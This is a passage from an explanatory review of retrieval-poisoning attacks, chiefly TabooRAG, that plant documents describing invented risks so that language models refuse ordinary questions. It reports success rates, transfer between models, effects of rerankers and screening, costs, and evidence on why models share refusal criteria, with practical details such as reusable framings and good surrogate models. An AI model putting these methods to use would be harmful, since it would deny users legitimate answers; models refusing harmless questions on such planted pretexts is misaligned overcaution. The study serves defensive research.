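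The results varied little from run to run, with a standard deviation between 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 4.2 for jamming. However, every run used the same questions, so this measures only the chance variation in writing the documents. GPT-5.2 had answered only about 110 of the 200 NQ questions without an attack, so a different sample of questions could easily move its result by eight points in either direction.

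Each run tested nine models on 600 questions, making 5,400 question-model pairs. About 3,460 pairs were left after excluding the questions that the system couldn't answer before the attack. HotpotQA lost the most, with only about 780 of its 1,800 pairs remaining, or fewer than 90 questions per model on average. People also checked GPT-5.2's verdicts on all 17,300 replies from the five runs. GPT-5.2 had mistaken 0.8% of the genuine answers for refusals and missed 0.4% of the refusals, so errors in judging can't explain the results.

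Changing the target's prompt template made little difference to this attack on average. With another general-purpose template, its mean rate on NQ was 65.0%, compared with 68.3% originally, while jamming's fell from 32.9% to 8.5%. The researchers point out that a template stressing safety made some models easier to block. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 61.6% to 81.0%, but Qwen3.5 35B's fell from 69.3% to 56.8%, and the mean for the nine models was 68.7%, almost the same as before. On this evidence, telling a model to be careful has little effect on the attack's average success, but it can make a large difference for a particular model.

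### Compared with simpler attacks

Li and colleagues compared TabooRAG with five other attacks: jamming, MutedRAG, WDoS, PoisonedRAG and AuthChain. AuthChain is an attack on integrity, similar to PoisonedRAG. It plants a single document that supports its claim with a chain of invented evidence and an air of authority. The researchers adapted PoisonedRAG and AuthChain by making a refusal the "false answer".

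The next table averages the results over the nine models. For each model, it uses whichever of the five rival attacks did best on that dataset. As before, "screened" means that Prompt-Guard checked the uploads.

| Dataset | TabooRAG | Best rival | TabooRAG, screened | Best rival, screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 68.3% | 48.8% | 66.1% | 31.6% |
| MS-MARCO | 57.5% | 39.1% | 56.7% | 31.3% |
| HotpotQA | 72.9% | 95.0% | 63.5% | 48.5% |
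| All three | 66.2% | 61.0% | 62.1% | 37.1% |

With screening, TabooRAG blocked 62.1% of questions, compared with 37.1% for the best rivals, and led in all 27 combinations of model and dataset. Three of those leads, all over AuthChain on HotpotQA, were smaller than two percentage points, which is about how much results varied between runs.

Without screening, TabooRAG led in only 17 of the 27, and its mean was just five points above the 61.0% averaged by the best rival in each. That comparison understates its lead over any single rival, since the closest, WDoS, averaged 50.1%. But on HotpotQA, WDoS beat TabooRAG on every model except GPT-5.2, usually by a wide margin. WDoS also needs only a fixed template, so it is the greater threat to questions like HotpotQA's where nobody screens uploads. TabooRAG matters most for systems that already filter out instructions.

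Screening stopped some TabooRAG documents on HotpotQA, where GPT-5.2's rate fell from 94.5% to 76.0%, but made almost no difference on the other two datasets. This may be because the documents cited different kinds of risk. HotpotQA asks mostly about particular people, organisations and works, and the successful documents there relied more on privacy and legal restrictions. MS-MARCO has more how-to and medical questions, for which physical harm worked more often. Text about what the law forbids probably sounds more like a command than text about contaminated tea, which could make a classifier more likely to flag it. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

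PoisonedRAG is better at its original task, getting models to give false answers, than the comparison suggests. On MS-MARCO, it got the nine models to give the attacker's false answer to 53.4% of questions on average, but to refuse only 31.6%. AuthChain caused refusals more often than false answers on that dataset, so neither kind of attack is always easier.

### Reaching the prompt is the harder part

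On NQ, TabooRAG's documents reached GPT-5.2's prompt for 82.4% of questions and blocked answers to 76.3% of all questions, so about 93% of the documents that reached the prompt prevented an answer. That share was 97% on MS-MARCO, where 70.6% of documents reached the prompt, and 94.5% on HotpotQA, where all of them did. All three shares are higher than those for WDoS, the most effective earlier attack by this measure.

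To achieve this, TabooRAG rewords the question instead of copying it and adds several sentences about an invented risk. As a result, its documents reached the prompt less often than jamming's on NQ and MS-MARCO. According to Li and colleagues, MS-MARCO is the hardest dataset because many of its genuine documents begin with the user's question or something very close to it.

Other models refused less consistently after seeing the document. The choice of language model doesn't affect the retriever, so the documents for HotpotQA presumably reached the other models' prompts nearly every time too. If so, the HotpotQA column of the first table approximates how often a document causes a refusal once a model has seen it. This rate ranges from 61% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 3 8B to 94.5% for GPT-5.2. At the lower end, many attacks therefore failed even though the model had seen the document.

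To test whether the attack depended on displacing genuine documents, the researchers put every document known to contain an NQ question's answer into its prompt. TabooRAG still blocked questions when the answer was in the prompt. Its average over the nine models fell only from 68.3% to 63.2%, and on GPT-5.2 it rose slightly, to 77.8%. PoisonedRAG, which plants enough documents to fill all five places in the prompt, fell from an average of 43.7% to 7.7%, so it evidently depended on keeping the answer out.

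Retrieving more documents didn't weaken the attack either. As the number rose from one to ten, the planted document reached the prompt more often and the system generally refused more. Sullutrone and colleagues had found that extra passages usually reduced refusals. The results may differ because their risky passages were only sensitive, while a TabooRAG document presents the question itself as a risk, and more passages about the subject don't refute that.

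The target in the main tests had a basic retriever, which only compares vectors. Many real systems add a keyword search, which favours documents that share words with the question, especially rare words. Some also add a reranker, a second model that reads the question alongside each candidate document and reorders the candidates. The table shows the effect of these additions when GPT-5.2 was the target. BGE and Qwen3 are rerankers.

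| Retrieval method | NQ: reached prompt | NQ: blocked | MS-MARCO: reached prompt | MS-MARCO: blocked | HotpotQA: reached prompt | HotpotQA: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors only | 82.4% | 76.3% | 70.6% | 68.5% | 100.0% | 94.5% |
| Vectors and keywords | 95.4% | 84.3% | 90.8% | 86.9% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Vectors, BGE reranker | 85.2% | 77.8% | 57.5% | 54.9% | 96.9% | 70.8% |
| Vectors, Qwen3 reranker | 98.1% | 89.8% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 98.5% | 75.4% |
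| Vectors and keywords, BGE reranker | 80.6% | 75.9% | 62.7% | 62.1% | 96.9% | 87.7% |
| Vectors and keywords, Qwen3 reranker | 98.1% | 88.9% | 68.6% | 62.7% | 98.5% | 96.9% |

Keyword search made the system easier to attack on all three datasets, probably because the planted documents repeat the question's main terms. Rerankers had mixed effects. On NQ, the Qwen3 reranker selected the planted document almost every time, as expected for a document that is about the question. On MS-MARCO, both rerankers let fewer planted documents through.

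On HotpotQA, with a reranker but no keyword search, the planted document nearly always reached the prompt but blocked only 71 to 75% of the questions. The reranker may have supplied better evidence for these questions, which require several facts. But then it should also have weakened the attack when combined with keyword search, and in those tests the attack blocked 88 to 97%. GPT-5.2 could answer only about 65 HotpotQA questions even without the attack, which is too few to settle why the results differ.

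The attacker didn't need to know which embedding model the target used. In a test on NQ with Qwen3 32B as the writer, average success was 65.8% when the imitation system used Contriever, the target's embedding model, and 65.7% when it used a different one. Embedding models are all designed to place texts on the same subject close together, so a document that closely follows the question should rank well in most of them.

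All these systems retrieve once and then answer, so the results may not apply to more complicated designs. *Architecture Matters* (2026) compares how often planted documents led different retrieval systems to give wrong answers, counting only the questions that each system had answered correctly without an attack. The rate was 81.9% for a standard system, 43.8% for an agentic one, in which the model directs its own searches, and 24.4% for another design. All three were about 92% accurate when nobody attacked them. These attacks aimed to cause wrong answers, and attacks that aim to cause refusals could work differently. A model that searches again might find no trace of the supposed tea investigation and answer after all, or it might stop as soon as it read about the danger.

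### What the library adds

Much of TabooRAG's effectiveness comes from its library of past successes. On NQ with GPT-5.2, its success rate was 76.3% with the library and 46.3% without it. The lower rate is only slightly above the 42.8% achieved by PoisonedRAG, the best rival on that model and dataset when nobody screened uploads.

Some framings evidently work for whole classes of questions, so a program can reuse one it has already found. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Li and colleagues found that the library reduced the number of drafts by roughly 70 to 80% when Qwen3 32B wrote the documents.

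The researchers also used that version to test whether one model could use another's library. They gave the approaches that GPT-5.2 had collected on HotpotQA to three less capable models, which then wrote documents for NQ questions. Compared with starting from an empty library, the success rate against GPT-5.2 rose from 44.3% to 63.4% for Gemma 3 12B, from 60.7% to 69.9% for Qwen3 32B, and from 58.6% to 67.5% for GPT-5 mini. An attacker with a modest open model could therefore benefit from approaches that somebody else had collected with a stronger one. The gain also suggests that the approaches aren't tied to one set of questions, since HotpotQA's are mostly longer and more complicated than those in NQ.

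The library makes the average results less representative of an attacker targeting a single question, such as a hotel owner who wants to suppress complaints about noise. That person would start with an empty library unless they could get an existing one, so the 46.3% may be a better guide to their chances.

### What it costs

TabooRAG made nine model calls per question and used about 17,000 tokens on average, compared with 3,913 calls and 3.5 million tokens for the jamming attack of Shafran and colleagues.

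The search was easy, since nine calls allow only two or three drafts. GPT-5.2 needs one call to invent the competing documents and another to write the question's profile. Each draft that passes the ranking test then takes three more calls, to write it, to get the surrogate's reply and to judge that reply. The average presumably includes the savings from the library, so a search without the library would take more calls.

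MutedRAG, WDoS and PoisonedRAG all cost less to run than TabooRAG. The first two fill in ready-made text and need no model calls, and PoisonedRAG needs three. AuthChain costs slightly more, with 11 calls and about 23,000 tokens. All of these attacks cost so little that the differences don't matter to most attackers. Getting the documents published somewhere that the target will index is probably a bigger obstacle, and TabooRAG needs one document for every question it blocks.

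### Which questions it can block

Ordinary over-refusal mostly affects questions that sound dangerous. If TabooRAG worked only on those, it would be a much narrower threat. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the 600 test questions, and it classified 508 (84.7%) as far from any risk and the rest as harmless but close to a sensitive subject.

| Dataset | Far from risk | Close to risk |
|---|---|---|
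| NQ | 179 | 21 |
| MS-MARCO | 136 | 64 |
| HotpotQA | 193 | 7 |

MS-MARCO has the most questions close to risk because people often search the web for health information. A single model sorted the questions by how close they were to risk, and the same model also wrote the documents and was one of the targets. The sorting covers all the questions tested, so the share that were far from risk could be different among the blocked questions.

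The HotpotQA results show that it can't be very different, at least for that dataset. Only seven of the 200 questions were close to risk. GPT-5.2 could answer about 65 of the 200 without an attack, and the attack blocked roughly 61 of those, so at least 54 of the blocked questions must have been far from any risk. MS-MARCO had nine times as many questions close to risk but the lowest success rate of the three datasets, mostly because fewer of the documents reached the prompt. TabooRAG's success therefore depends much less on whether a question already sounds dangerous than on whether the attack's document gets retrieved.

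## How well the attacks transfer to other models and proprietary systems

In a transfer test, the attacker prepares a text using one model and then tries it, unchanged, on another. This is harder than attacking a proprietary model directly, because the attacker can't use the target's replies to improve the text.

A high success rate in a direct attack is weak evidence that the attack will transfer. Shafran and colleagues blocked three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, but they had run their search against GPT-4o mini itself. Their separate transfer results are much lower.

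### Early attacks rarely carried over

Zhang and colleagues optimised texts to make Llama Guard 3 block harmless requests, and it blocked 98.8% of them. They then tried the same texts on four other models. The table compares the results with those for texts optimised directly on each of those models.

| Target | Text from Llama Guard 3 | Text optimised on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 65.8% | 97.2% |
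| Vicuna 7B | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Llama Guard | 27.8% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 15.5% |

The GPT-4o figure in the last column comes from a weaker search that used only the model's replies. That search was still far more effective than transfer, which blocked almost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better between models with similar architectures or training data. Llama Guard 2 fits this, because Meta built it and Llama Guard 3 on closely related versions of Llama. Vicuna fits less well, because it is a chatbot, yet the attack texts succeeded against it about twice as often as against the original Llama Guard, which does the same job as Llama Guard 3. They also describe Vicuna as generally weak against adversarial text, so a target's weakness may matter as much as its similarity to the surrogate, though four targets are too few to separate the two effects.

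Jamming documents transferred even less. Shafran and colleagues made documents using each of six open models and tested them on the other five, with the same collection and embedding model. They measured transfer on the NQ questions that both models had answered before the attack. Across all 90 combinations of surrogate, target and chosen refusal, the success rate ranged from 0 to 19% and averaged about 7%, compared with about 51% for the same documents on the models they were made for.

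Attacks transferred no better between closely related models. The average was also about 7% between the two sizes of Llama 2 and between the two sizes of Vicuna. Llama 3.1 8B was the easiest target, at 13 to 19% whatever the surrogate. It also failed to answer many of the questions without an attack, so a small disturbance may have been enough to stop it from answering.

The average is low partly because the researchers counted every document they had prepared, including the roughly half that had never worked on the surrogate. Even if all the successes came from the half that had worked, the success rate for those documents would be only about 14%.

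The optimised words seem to have contributed very little on some targets. Jamming documents made for other models blocked answers to an average of 8% of questions on Llama 2 7B and 3% on Mistral. Documents containing only the user's question blocked more, at 17 to 20% on Llama 2 7B and 7 to 10% on Mistral, although the two tests didn't use exactly the same questions. On Vicuna 7B, the jamming documents averaged 3%, while the question alone blocked nothing.

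The researchers also tried the documents on eight larger or proprietary models. Each row of the next table covers 18 sets of documents, one for each combination of the six surrogates and three refusals.

| Target | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5% | 13% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 8% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 9% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2% | 7% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 8% | 4.3% |
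| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1% | 9% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1% | 6% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 5% | 1.8% |

Shafran and colleagues call this transfer limited but not negligible. Each test used at most 100 questions, so each rate represents a handful of failures. The optimised text may not have caused all of those failures, because a planted document also displaces a genuine one, and a model can change its answer from one attempt to the next.

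The 405B version of Llama 3.1 was more vulnerable than the 70B version. The researchers suggest this may be because Meta gave its flagship model stronger safety training, but the difference is under three percentage points, and they describe their results on larger models as inconclusive.

Jailbreaks often transfer between models, but jamming attacks transfer less well. Shafran and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the input the attacker controls, which is most of it in a jailbreak but only one document out of five in a jamming attack. They expect that optimising a document on several models at once would improve transfer, as it does for jailbreaks, but they didn't try it.

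Limited control can't be the whole explanation, because WDoS also plants only one document out of five. Its fixed template still blocked most HotpotQA questions on all nine models Li and colleagues tested, without being adjusted for any of them. An attacker can evidently block most questions with one document if its text doesn't depend on the quirks of a particular model.

### TabooRAG across nine models

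TabooRAG, which presents an ordinary question as a risk, was designed for transfer. In the standard set-up, the attacker's program got the surrogate model, DeepSeek V3.2, to refuse 98.0% of the NQ questions in the imitation retrieval system. Li and colleagues then planted the attacker's documents in the target system. The documents blocked 81.2% of questions when DeepSeek V3.2 was answering and an average of 66.7% with the other eight models.

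Moving from invented documents to a real collection therefore lowered the rate by about 17 percentage points, and changing the language model lowered it by about another 15. The comparison is approximate because the 98.0% includes questions that the target system couldn't answer in the first place. The target's retriever probably caused most of the first drop, since it selected only 82.4% of these documents on the questions that GPT-5.2 could answer.

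Li and colleagues then used each of the nine models in turn as the surrogate and tested the documents on all nine. GPT-5.2 still wrote every document. The table summarises the 81 results, all on NQ. The last column treats the model in that row as the target and gives the average rate at which documents made with the other eight surrogates blocked it.

| Surrogate | Blocked the surrogate itself | Blocked the other eight (average) | Blocked GPT-5.2 | As a target, blocked by the others' documents (average) |
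|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 72.4% | 83.3% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 79.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 66.7% | 76.3% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 68.8% | 65.3% | 72.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.9% | 63.8% | 74.1% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 65.0% | 63.0% | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 60.1% | 90.7% | 71.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 58.0% | 53.3% | 63.0% | 63.2% |
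| Gemma 3 12B | 54.0% | 53.2% | 61.1% | 63.3% |

On average, TabooRAG's documents blocked 70.5% of questions on the surrogate model they were prepared on and 63.3% on other models. About nine-tenths of the effect therefore carried over, compared with about one-seventh for jamming. TabooRAG's lowest rate between two different models was 42.3%, for documents prepared on Gemma 3 and used on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is more than twice jamming's highest.

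Similarity between models made little difference to transfer, which averaged 66% within the Qwen and DeepSeek families and 63% between families. For six of the nine targets, documents prepared on at least one other surrogate worked better than documents prepared on the target itself. The clearest case was Gemma 3, where documents prepared on the model itself blocked 54.0% of answers and documents prepared on Llama 3 8B blocked 70.1%.

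The best surrogate was Llama 3 8B, which anyone can download. It was the oldest model in the test and one of the smallest. Documents prepared on it blocked 83.3% of the questions that GPT-5.2 had answered, while documents prepared on GPT-5.2 blocked only 53.7% of questions on Llama 3 8B.

Retrieval can't explain why GPT-5.2's documents transferred poorly. They blocked 90.7% of the questions put to GPT-5.2 itself. A document counts as a success only if the retriever selected it, so the great majority must have reached the prompt. The other models received most of the same documents and often answered anyway.

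A plausible explanation for the asymmetry is that a draft must be stronger to block a surrogate that seldom refuses, which makes it more likely to work on other models. GPT-5.2 refuses readily when it reads this kind of document, so the attacker's program can stop at a fairly weak draft, whereas Llama 3 8B requires a stronger one. Consistent with this, the two models that were hardest to block, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 8B, made the best surrogates.

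The rest of the table gives this idea little support. DeepSeek V3.2 was the easiest model to block but the third-best surrogate, while Ministral 3 and Gemma 3 were about average as targets but clearly the worst surrogates. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between resisting other surrogates' documents and being a good surrogate is only about 0.4. Ministral and Gemma may have failed at an earlier stage, if the program often ran out of attempts or produced documents that ranked badly. That would explain why documents prepared on them worked poorly everywhere, including on Ministral and Gemma themselves.

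Small differences in the table don't mean much. The 83.3% is 90 of about 108 questions, and most of the figures appear to come from a single run. The order of the questions also affected the results, because the program reuses approaches that worked on earlier ones. When Li and colleagues shuffled the questions, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the surrogate, the rate on Gemma 3 rose from 63.8% to 75.9%, and the average for all nine models rose from 68.3% to 73.5%. Reversing the original order gave an average of 69.7%.

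### How much depended on GPT-5.2 writing the documents

The attacker had used GPT-5.2 to write the documents, so GPT-5.2 wasn't a wholly unfamiliar target. Li and colleagues repeated all 81 tests with Qwen3 32B as the writer. The average blocking rate for transfer between different models stayed almost the same, at 63.0%, so transfer in general doesn't depend on GPT-5.2's writing. But the average rate at which documents prepared on other models blocked GPT-5.2 fell from 71.9% to 60.5%, slightly below the average for all targets. For documents prepared on Llama 3 8B, it fell from 83.3% to 62.0%.

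The gap between the two directions of transfer, from GPT-5.2 to Llama 3 8B and back, also shrank when Qwen3 32B wrote the documents instead of GPT-5.2. It fell from about 30 percentage points to 11, because documents prepared on GPT-5.2 still had a 51.0% blocking rate on Llama 3 8B. Most of the original gap therefore came from how GPT-5.2 reacted to documents it had written itself.

The ranking of surrogates stayed partly the same after the change of writer. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 32B were again the best, both at about 68%, and Gemma 3 was again the worst, at 53%. GPT-5.2 remained a poor surrogate, at 59%, although it was now harder to block than most of the other models. This is further evidence against the idea that models that are harder to block make better surrogates.

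62.0% is a fairer estimate than 83.3% for an attacker who wants to block GPT-5.2 without using it to write anything. It is still more than seven times the highest rate at which jamming documents transferred to GPT-4o, although the models, questions and prompts all differ.

### Changing the rest of the system

A document prepared on a different system must also work with an unfamiliar prompt template, retriever and collection. In the main TabooRAG tests, the imitation system and the target used similar templates and retrieval methods, which helped the attacker. Changing the target's template had little effect on TabooRAG's average success. The table compares TabooRAG with the other attacks by the share of NQ questions blocked, averaged over the nine models.

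| Attack | Original template | Another general template | Template stressing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabooRAG | 68.3% | 65.0% | 68.7% |
| PoisonedRAG | 43.7% | 40.9% | 31.3% |
| WDoS | 37.1% | 34.8% | 34.7% |
| Jamming | 32.9% | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| AuthChain | 31.1% | 24.5% | 29.7% |
| MutedRAG | 19.5% | 18.1% | 19.4% |

Jamming lost most of its effect when the prompt template changed, even with the same language model. On Llama 3 8B, its success rate fell from 63.7% to 14.3% with the other general template. The search had evidently fitted the jamming document's wording to one prompt as well as to one model. A company that rewrites its template could therefore disable an existing jamming document without knowing about it.

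The other five attacks, which use ordinary language, generally kept most of their effect, with exceptions for particular models. PoisonedRAG's rate on GPT-5.2 fell from 42.8% to 13.0% when the template stressed safety, while MutedRAG's rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 74.8% to 91.2%. TabooRAG blocked 77.8% of questions on GPT-5.2 with either new template.

TabooRAG's documents also still worked when the retrieval method changed. When Li and colleagues added keyword search or rerankers to the system built on GPT-5.2, the attack's success rate rose in seven of the 15 combinations of retriever and dataset, fell in eight, and never dropped below 54.9%. The attacker's choice of embedding model made little difference.

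Retrieving more documents generally made TabooRAG more effective, but it weakened jamming in a small test of 50 questions per model by Shafran and colleagues. As the number of retrieved documents rose from three to ten, jamming's success rate fell from 72% to 26% on Vicuna 7B and from 60% to 51% on Llama 2 7B.

Shafran and colleagues left open whether an attacker could prepare a blocking document on a system whose collection differs from the target's. TabooRAG shows that this can work on the question-answering systems in these tests. Its imitation system contains only invented documents, so all its results involve a change of collection.

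### The evidence on proprietary systems

Li and colleagues tested TabooRAG on eight open models and one proprietary model, GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also judged which replies were refusals, but that matters less than its role as the writer, because people checked its verdicts in the main tests and found few errors.

A brief search of preprints found no independent replication of TabooRAG and no test of it on Claude, Gemini or a later GPT model. The transfer results for Claude and Gemini described here come from tests of jamming documents on versions that Anthropic and Google have since replaced. They are a poor guide to how current versions would respond to TabooRAG, because jamming hardly transferred to any model.

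Results on one GPT model may not hold for the next. *DenialRAG* (2026) compares several attacks that each plant a single document in a retrieval system. On all three of its datasets, the same attack was the most effective against GPT-5.2, and a different attack was the most effective against GPT-5.5. The paper doesn't test TabooRAG.

The researchers also built their own retrieval systems. Li and colleagues built theirs from public datasets and planted nothing in a public index or a commercial product. Shafran and colleagues likewise reached the proprietary models through their APIs, using a prompt and a document collection they had chosen. Testing GPT-5.2 through its API covers the model and whatever safeguards OpenAI applies there, but not ChatGPT or another company's search assistant built on the same model.

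An attack can have different results through an API and in a commercial product. Gemini, for example, refused Cohen's malware file through the API but not in Google's chatbot. A commercial search product also chooses which sites to index and how to rank them, and may run several searches for one question, so a planted page might never reach the model. Extra safeguards could stop the attack by filtering out the planted document, or help it if a guardrail that checks search results reacts to the invented danger and blocks the answer itself.

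Li and colleagues used only English text questions on general subjects in their tests. They leave other languages, images and specialised collections, such as medical or legal archives, to later work.

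## Why the same document makes different models refuse

TabooRAG's documents kept about 90% of their effect when the attacker moved them from one language model to another. Li and colleagues explain this with a hypothesis they call alignment homogeneity, which holds that developers train their models to refuse over the same kinds of risk and by similar criteria. If so, an invented danger that makes one model refuse will probably make others refuse too.

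The hypothesis is that the same documents tend to block different models because the models have had similar safety training. There is good evidence for this tendency, but it is much harder to establish that similar safety training is the cause, because models have a great deal else in common.

### What developers prohibit

Developers' published rules overlap only partly. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared 30 developers' usage policies as of April 2024 and found 127 different restrictions. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, and privacy, discrimination and harm to children in 21 each. But only eight policies restricted medical advice, and only seven mentioned weapons. Anthropic's policy had 69 restrictions, while Writer, a smaller company, had 14. Klyman counted two policies as sharing a restriction only if the wording was nearly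 identical, so the counts probably understate how much the policies agree in substance.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) groups similar restrictions from 16 policies by nine developers. It arranges the policies in 13 sets. More than ten sets mention each of the main threats to computer security, but only six discuss the dangers of letting a model operate other systems autonomously. Policies that cover the same subject can also differ in the details. OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's rules for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession, and also named accounting.

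The three kinds of invented risk in TabooRAG match common rules. Social bias matches the rules on discrimination and harassment, compliance risk matches those on privacy and misinformation, and physical harm matches those on violent content.

Usage policies are indirect evidence because they govern what people may do with a model, not what the model refuses. But the two are connected. Klyman points out that the risks Meta targeted in Llama 2's safety training correspond to its usage policy, and that Anthropic checked whether Claude 3 mistook harmless prompts for violations of Anthropic's policy. The connection is harder to check for Alibaba's Qwen. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* leaves out Alibaba's policy because it was too general to add any categories, but TabooRAG still blocked the Qwen models, which were three of the nine it was tested on.

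Developers who agree on what is dangerous can still set very different thresholds for refusing. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, answered nearly all the hard OR-Bench prompts, while Claude 2.1 refused nearly all of them. Shared categories of danger alone therefore can't explain why one document makes many models refuse.

### Which kinds of risk worked

Li and colleagues looked in the attack's records for criteria that models share when they refuse. They had Qwen3 32B write documents to make each of several surrogate models refuse, and noted whether each successful document relied on physical harm, social bias or compliance risk. On MS-MARCO, the mix of these three was very similar across the surrogate models.

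This is weak evidence, because the mix may depend more on Qwen3 32B, which writes the documents, than on the surrogates. Qwen3 32B chooses a kind of risk before the surrogate has replied, and has no reason to change it unless the document fails. If its first or second choice usually works, the successful documents will contain the kinds of risk it tends to choose, and the mix will be similar for every surrogate. The researchers also compared models only on MS-MARCO, which they picked because one kind of risk predominated there most clearly, and this left less room for differences between models. A better test would be to write one document of each kind for every question, then check whether the same kind works best on every model.

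### How far the models agree

The main evidence comes from comparing which models refused for each document. Li and colleagues gave each of the nine models the same question, blocking document and prompt template, with the same retrieval settings. Most of the comparisons use 200 questions that all nine models had answered before the attack.

Two models that refuse often will agree often, even if their refusals are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

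$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*_o is the share of questions on which two models have the same outcome, and *p*_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose an attack makes each of two models refuse 70% of questions. By chance, both would refuse 49% of questions and both would answer 9%, so they would agree on 58%. If they actually agreed on 79%, kappa would be 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

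The average kappa across all pairs of models was 0.249. To find out what chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the results 10,000 times, keeping the number of refusals for each model and dataset the same. In 95% of the shuffles, the average kappa fell between −0.020 and 0.023, so the models agreed more than chance would explain, but only modestly. In the example above, a kappa of 0.249 would raise agreement from 58% to about 68%.

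The researchers also counted how many of the nine models each document blocked. The variance of that count was 3.2 times what it would have been if the models had reacted independently, which means that more documents than expected blocked nearly every model or hardly any.

They then looked for patterns involving more than two models. After subtracting each model's average success rate on each dataset, they calculated the correlation between every pair of models and split the table of correlations into patterns of variation. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the total variation it accounts for. The nine eigenvalues add up to nine, so if the models had nothing in common, each would be close to one.

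The first eigenvalue was 3.29, or 36.6% of the total variance. In 95% of simulations with independent models, it stayed below 1.37. The second eigenvalue was 1.00, no higher than expected by chance. All nine models contributed to the first component in the same direction, so a single scale can rank the documents from those that block many models to those that block few. However, this scale leaves most of the variation unexplained.

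If every pair among *n* models had the same correlation *r*, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The last column of the table gives the *r* that this formula implies for each eigenvalue, so that analyses with different numbers of models can be compared.

| Analysis | Questions | Models | First eigenvalue | Chance threshold | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 330 | 9 | 3.29 | 1.37 | 0.29 |
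| Questions all nine models could answer | 200 | 9 | 3.33 | 1.44 | 0.29 |
| Without the surrogate, DeepSeek V3.2 | 326 | 8 | 2.98 | 1.35 | 0.28 |
| One model per family | 324 | 6 | 2.41 | 1.28 | 0.28 |
| NQ only | 123 | 9 | 3.57 | 1.64 | 0.32 |
| MS-MARCO only | 118 | 9 | 3.36 | 1.61 | 0.30 |
| HotpotQA only | 89 | 9 | 2.93 | 1.82 | 0.24 |

The correlation between models hardly changes when only one model from each family is kept, so it isn't due to closely related models such as the three Qwen models. It also holds when the surrogate used to prepare the documents is excluded. But a correlation of 0.29 means one model's results account for only about 8% of the variation in another's. The 3.2-fold variance corresponds to nearly the same correlation, 0.28, and kappa is also closely related. All three measures describe the same finding, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

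Together, several weakly related models can still predict fairly well which questions another model will refuse. For each target model, Li and colleagues ranked the questions by the share of models from other families that refused them. They scored the ranking with AUROC, the probability that a question the target refused ranks above one it answered. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The average was 0.803, with scores from 0.630 to 0.936 across the 27 combinations of model and dataset. An attacker who tried a document on several unrelated models would therefore learn a good deal, but far from everything, about its chances of working on another.

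All of these figures could overstate agreement between the models if they included documents that never reached the prompt, because such a document blocks none of the nine models. The main eigenvalue analysis avoids this problem by covering only documents that the retriever selected. The paper does not state whether the 200 questions behind kappa and AUROC were restricted in the same way, but the results suggest that they were. In the main tests, about a fifth of the documents failed to reach GPT-5.2's prompt. By a rough calculation, including that many would have doubled the correlation between models, but the correlation for the 200 questions is almost the same as for the 330. Agreement also exceeded chance on HotpotQA, where the retriever selected nearly every document.

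### A check for shared wording

Some documents might make many models refuse only because they contain certain words. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each model to predict refusals from the words and two-word phrases in the question and document. They then subtracted each classifier's predictions from the results and measured the remaining agreement between models. The first eigenvalue was 3.33, the same as before the subtraction, so they conclude that the agreement goes beyond surface wording.

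The check removed almost nothing because the classifier predicted so poorly. Within a given model and dataset, its AUROC was 0.472, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.791 for predictions based on the other eight models. Each version of the classifier learned from only about 160 examples. The result rules out an obvious giveaway word that it could have learned from so few examples, but not subtler features of the text, such as how serious the invented danger sounds or how well the document explains it.

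### Signs of refusal inside the models

If shared safety criteria cause these refusals, a blocking document should produce the same internal changes as a harmful request. Li and colleagues tested this in five open models: Llama 3 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3.5 9B. They found a refusal direction in each and scored prompts by how far their activations lay along it. They calibrated the scores on 300 harmless and 100 harmful requests, so that a prompt scoring zero was equally likely to belong to either group.

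On all five models, TabooRAG's prompts leaned toward the harmful side, and a substantial share passed zero. The researchers plot the scores as curves without giving percentages.

The scores seem to separate at least some refusals that follow an order from refusals that resemble safety refusals. WDoS prompts moved toward the harmless side on the newer models, even though those models mostly obeyed the prompts' order to refuse on HotpotQA. This counts against the possibility that any prompt a model is about to refuse scores highly, whatever the reason.

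They are less useful for separating safety refusals from admissions of ignorance. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of matched questions. Each set contained a question about something fictional or unknowable, a question about something real but sensitive, and an answerable version of each. For example, one question might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another for a real person's private number.

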